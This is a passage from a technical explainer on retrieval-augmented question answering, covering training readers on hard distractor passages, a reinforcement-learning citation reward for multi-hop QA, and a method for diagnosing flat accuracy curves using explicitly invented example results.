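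Jin and colleagues also trained Gemma-2 9B on passages from BM25, e5 or both, then tested it on Natural Questions with two retrievers it had not seen in training, Contriever and BGE. Every version improved with every retriever, and training on both sources worked best. The model trained on BM25 did better with Contriever, while the one trained on e5 did better with BGE, another dense retriever. This suggests that models learn to resist the kinds of distractors they have seen. Training with 40 passages per question also worked better than training with 10 or 20 at every tested value of k.

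Amiraz and colleagues instead chose the most distracting passages they could find. They trained Llama-3.2 3B and Llama-3.1 8B on 800 Natural Questions items, each with five passages. Half the items had one relevant passage and four hard distractors. The other half had only distractors, and the model still had to give the correct answer. They compared this with training on ordinary search results. The table shows accuracy on WebQuestions, which they did not use in training.

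| Reader | Training passages | No relevant passage | Relevant passage present | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | No training | 21.4% | 54.4% | 41.9% |
| 3B | Ordinary top five | 20.7% | 55.1% | 42.1% |
| 3B | Hard distractors | 35.0% | 58.7% | 49.7% |
| 8B | No training | 19.0% | 53.8% | 40.6% |
| 8B | Ordinary top five | 28.4% | 59.9% | 48.0% |
| 8B | Hard distractors | 36.8% | 59.7% | 51.0% |

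The published figure of "up to 7.5%" comes from the 3B model, which scored 7.6 points higher than with ordinary training. Most of that gain came from questions without a relevant passage, which the model has to answer from parametric knowledge. This training method therefore seems to teach models mainly to keep answers they already know.

When a relevant passage was present, the 8B model sometimes did worse after training on hard distractors than after ordinary training. On Natural Questions, it scored 59.8% with hard distractors and 63.2% with reranked search results. Learning to distrust passages may therefore make a model miss some evidence, which would matter most for questions about private documents. Training a model to answer when the evidence is missing could also encourage it to guess.

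### Rewarding the right citations

Huang, Madala and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Distractor Documents in Multi-Hop QA with Reinforcement and Curriculum Learning*, trained a model specifically for multi-hop questions. Their model, RAG-RL, reasons about the passages, then gives an answer and cites the passages that support it. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several responses and learns from a score for each one. Apart from a reward for correct formatting, the score was

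5 · (1 if the answer is exactly right, otherwise 0) + 5 · (share of gold passages cited) − 2 · (number of wrong citations)

On a three-hop question, a correct answer that cites two of the three gold passages and one distractor scores 5 + 3.3 − 2 = 6.3. The same answer would score 10 if it cited only the three gold passages.

The longer the chain, the less the score favors citing an uncertain passage. For n hops, a correct citation adds 5/n and a wrong one subtracts 2, so citing a passage raises the expected score only if the probability that it is gold is above 2 / (2 + 5/n). This threshold is 44% for two hops and 62% for four. A model trained this way may therefore learn to leave out uncertain links, though it can still use a passage in its reasoning without citing it.

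Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 5,000 questions from each dataset. One version had the full set of distractors throughout training, while another had at most one distractor for the first half and the full set for the second half. The table shows answer F1.

| Training | HotpotQA, gold only | HotpotQA, with distractors | 2Wiki, gold only | 2Wiki, with distractors | MuSiQue, gold only | MuSiQue, with distractors |
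|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9 | 60.7 | 70.3 | 48.7 | 41.2 | 25.9 |
| Always all distractors | 74.3 | 66.0 | 71.8 | 68.0 | 54.6 | 40.9 |
| Few, then all | 76.2 | 68.9 | 75.1 | 70.8 | 65.1 | 47.2 |

Mixing in easy examples worked better than training only on hard ones. In a related version that raised the difficulty gradually, shuffling the examples made almost no difference, so the mix probably matters more than the order. The researchers suggest that easy examples teach the model to cite before it has to sort through distractors.

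On 2WikiMultihopQA, the better training method reduced the loss caused by distractors from 21.6 points to 4.3. On MuSiQue, the loss rose from 15.3 points to 17.9, but the model's score with gold passages alone rose by 23.9 points, so it kept a larger share of that score. Because that gain came without distractors present, much of what the model learned on MuSiQue was unrelated to ignoring them.

Some of the improvement may not involve reasoning. Training that rewarded only correct formatting still raised the MuSiQue score with distractors from 25.9 to 41.3, 72% of the full gain. The required format separates the final answer from the explanation, and F1 penalises extra words, so the untrained model may have lost points for its style. Even so, rewarding answers and citations added another 5.9 points.

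Training helped with long reasoning chains as much as with short ones. After training on 19,900 MuSiQue questions, F1 with distractors rose by 28 points on two-hop questions, 31 on three-hop and 30 on four-hop. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that a small amount of fine-tuning on one competing chain prepared Llama 2 to handle several.

However, the prompts always contained all the gold passages, and the distractors came from the datasets themselves. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the model would behave with another retriever or with missing evidence.

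### Diagnosing a flat curve

Before choosing a remedy, a developer can measure which problem lowers accuracy the most. The measurement requires several hundred development questions with known gold passages, and the reader, prompt and scoring method must stay the same throughout.

The developer scores the reader with no passages (N), with the gold passages alone (G), with the gold passages among distractors (D), and with the ordinary top k (T). To build the prompts for D, the developer starts with the top k and replaces the lowest-ranked distractors with any missing gold passages. D and T then use the same number of passages, and

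T = G − (G − D) − (D − T)

G − D is the loss from distractors, including the effects of length and position. D − T is the loss from missing evidence. Measuring D and T at both ends of the flat stretch shows whether these losses change as k increases.

In the invented results below, all four systems have 40% accuracy with the ordinary top k passages, at both k = 5 and k = 20.

| System | N | G | D at k = 5 | D at k = 20 | T at both k |
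|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 65% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| B | 15% | 65% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| C | 15% | 44% | 42% | 42% | 40% |
| D | 42% | 65% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

System A is still finding new evidence. Its loss from missing evidence falls from 20 points to 10, but its loss from distractors rises from 5 to 15, so the total loss stays at 25 points. It should keep searching widely but give the reader model fewer passages, or use a reader model trained on distractors. Replacing the distractors with random passages of the same length would show whether their content causes the loss. If accuracy stays low with random passages, shorter extracts or having the model recite the evidence before answering may help more than a better filter.

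In system B, the extra passages neither do further harm nor add useful evidence. A filter would recover at most the 5 points lost to distractors. Recovering the larger loss of 20 points would take a better retriever or another search whose query names the bridge entity.

System C's reader does badly even with perfect evidence. The developer should first read some of the answers marked wrong, because exact match may have rejected correct ones. If those answers are wrong, the developer can have the model write out its reasoning, train it to link facts, or replace it with a stronger one. Changing k or the retriever could add only a few points.

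System D does better without retrieval. It scores high with gold passages, so it can use good evidence. The search is therefore failing, and the passages it returns are probably making the model get questions wrong that it would otherwise answer correctly. Comparing the answers with and without passages would confirm this. The main remedy is better retrieval, but the system could also skip the search for questions it can answer reliably, or use a reader trained on hard distractors.

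Small gaps may be due to chance, so the developer should also count how many answers change between conditions before adding a new component.

The results from Iratni and colleagues allow part of this diagnosis for a real system, assuming that their perfect-retrieval test also used MuSiQue. Their reader scored 56.4% with the gold passages alone, 48.1% with the gold passages among five, and 17.7% with the ordinary top five from their strongest pipeline. Distractors lowered its score by about 8 points and missing evidence by about 30. This is why even a perfect selector, choosing from those five passages, would have added only 3.9 points, and why better search would have helped more than better filtering.
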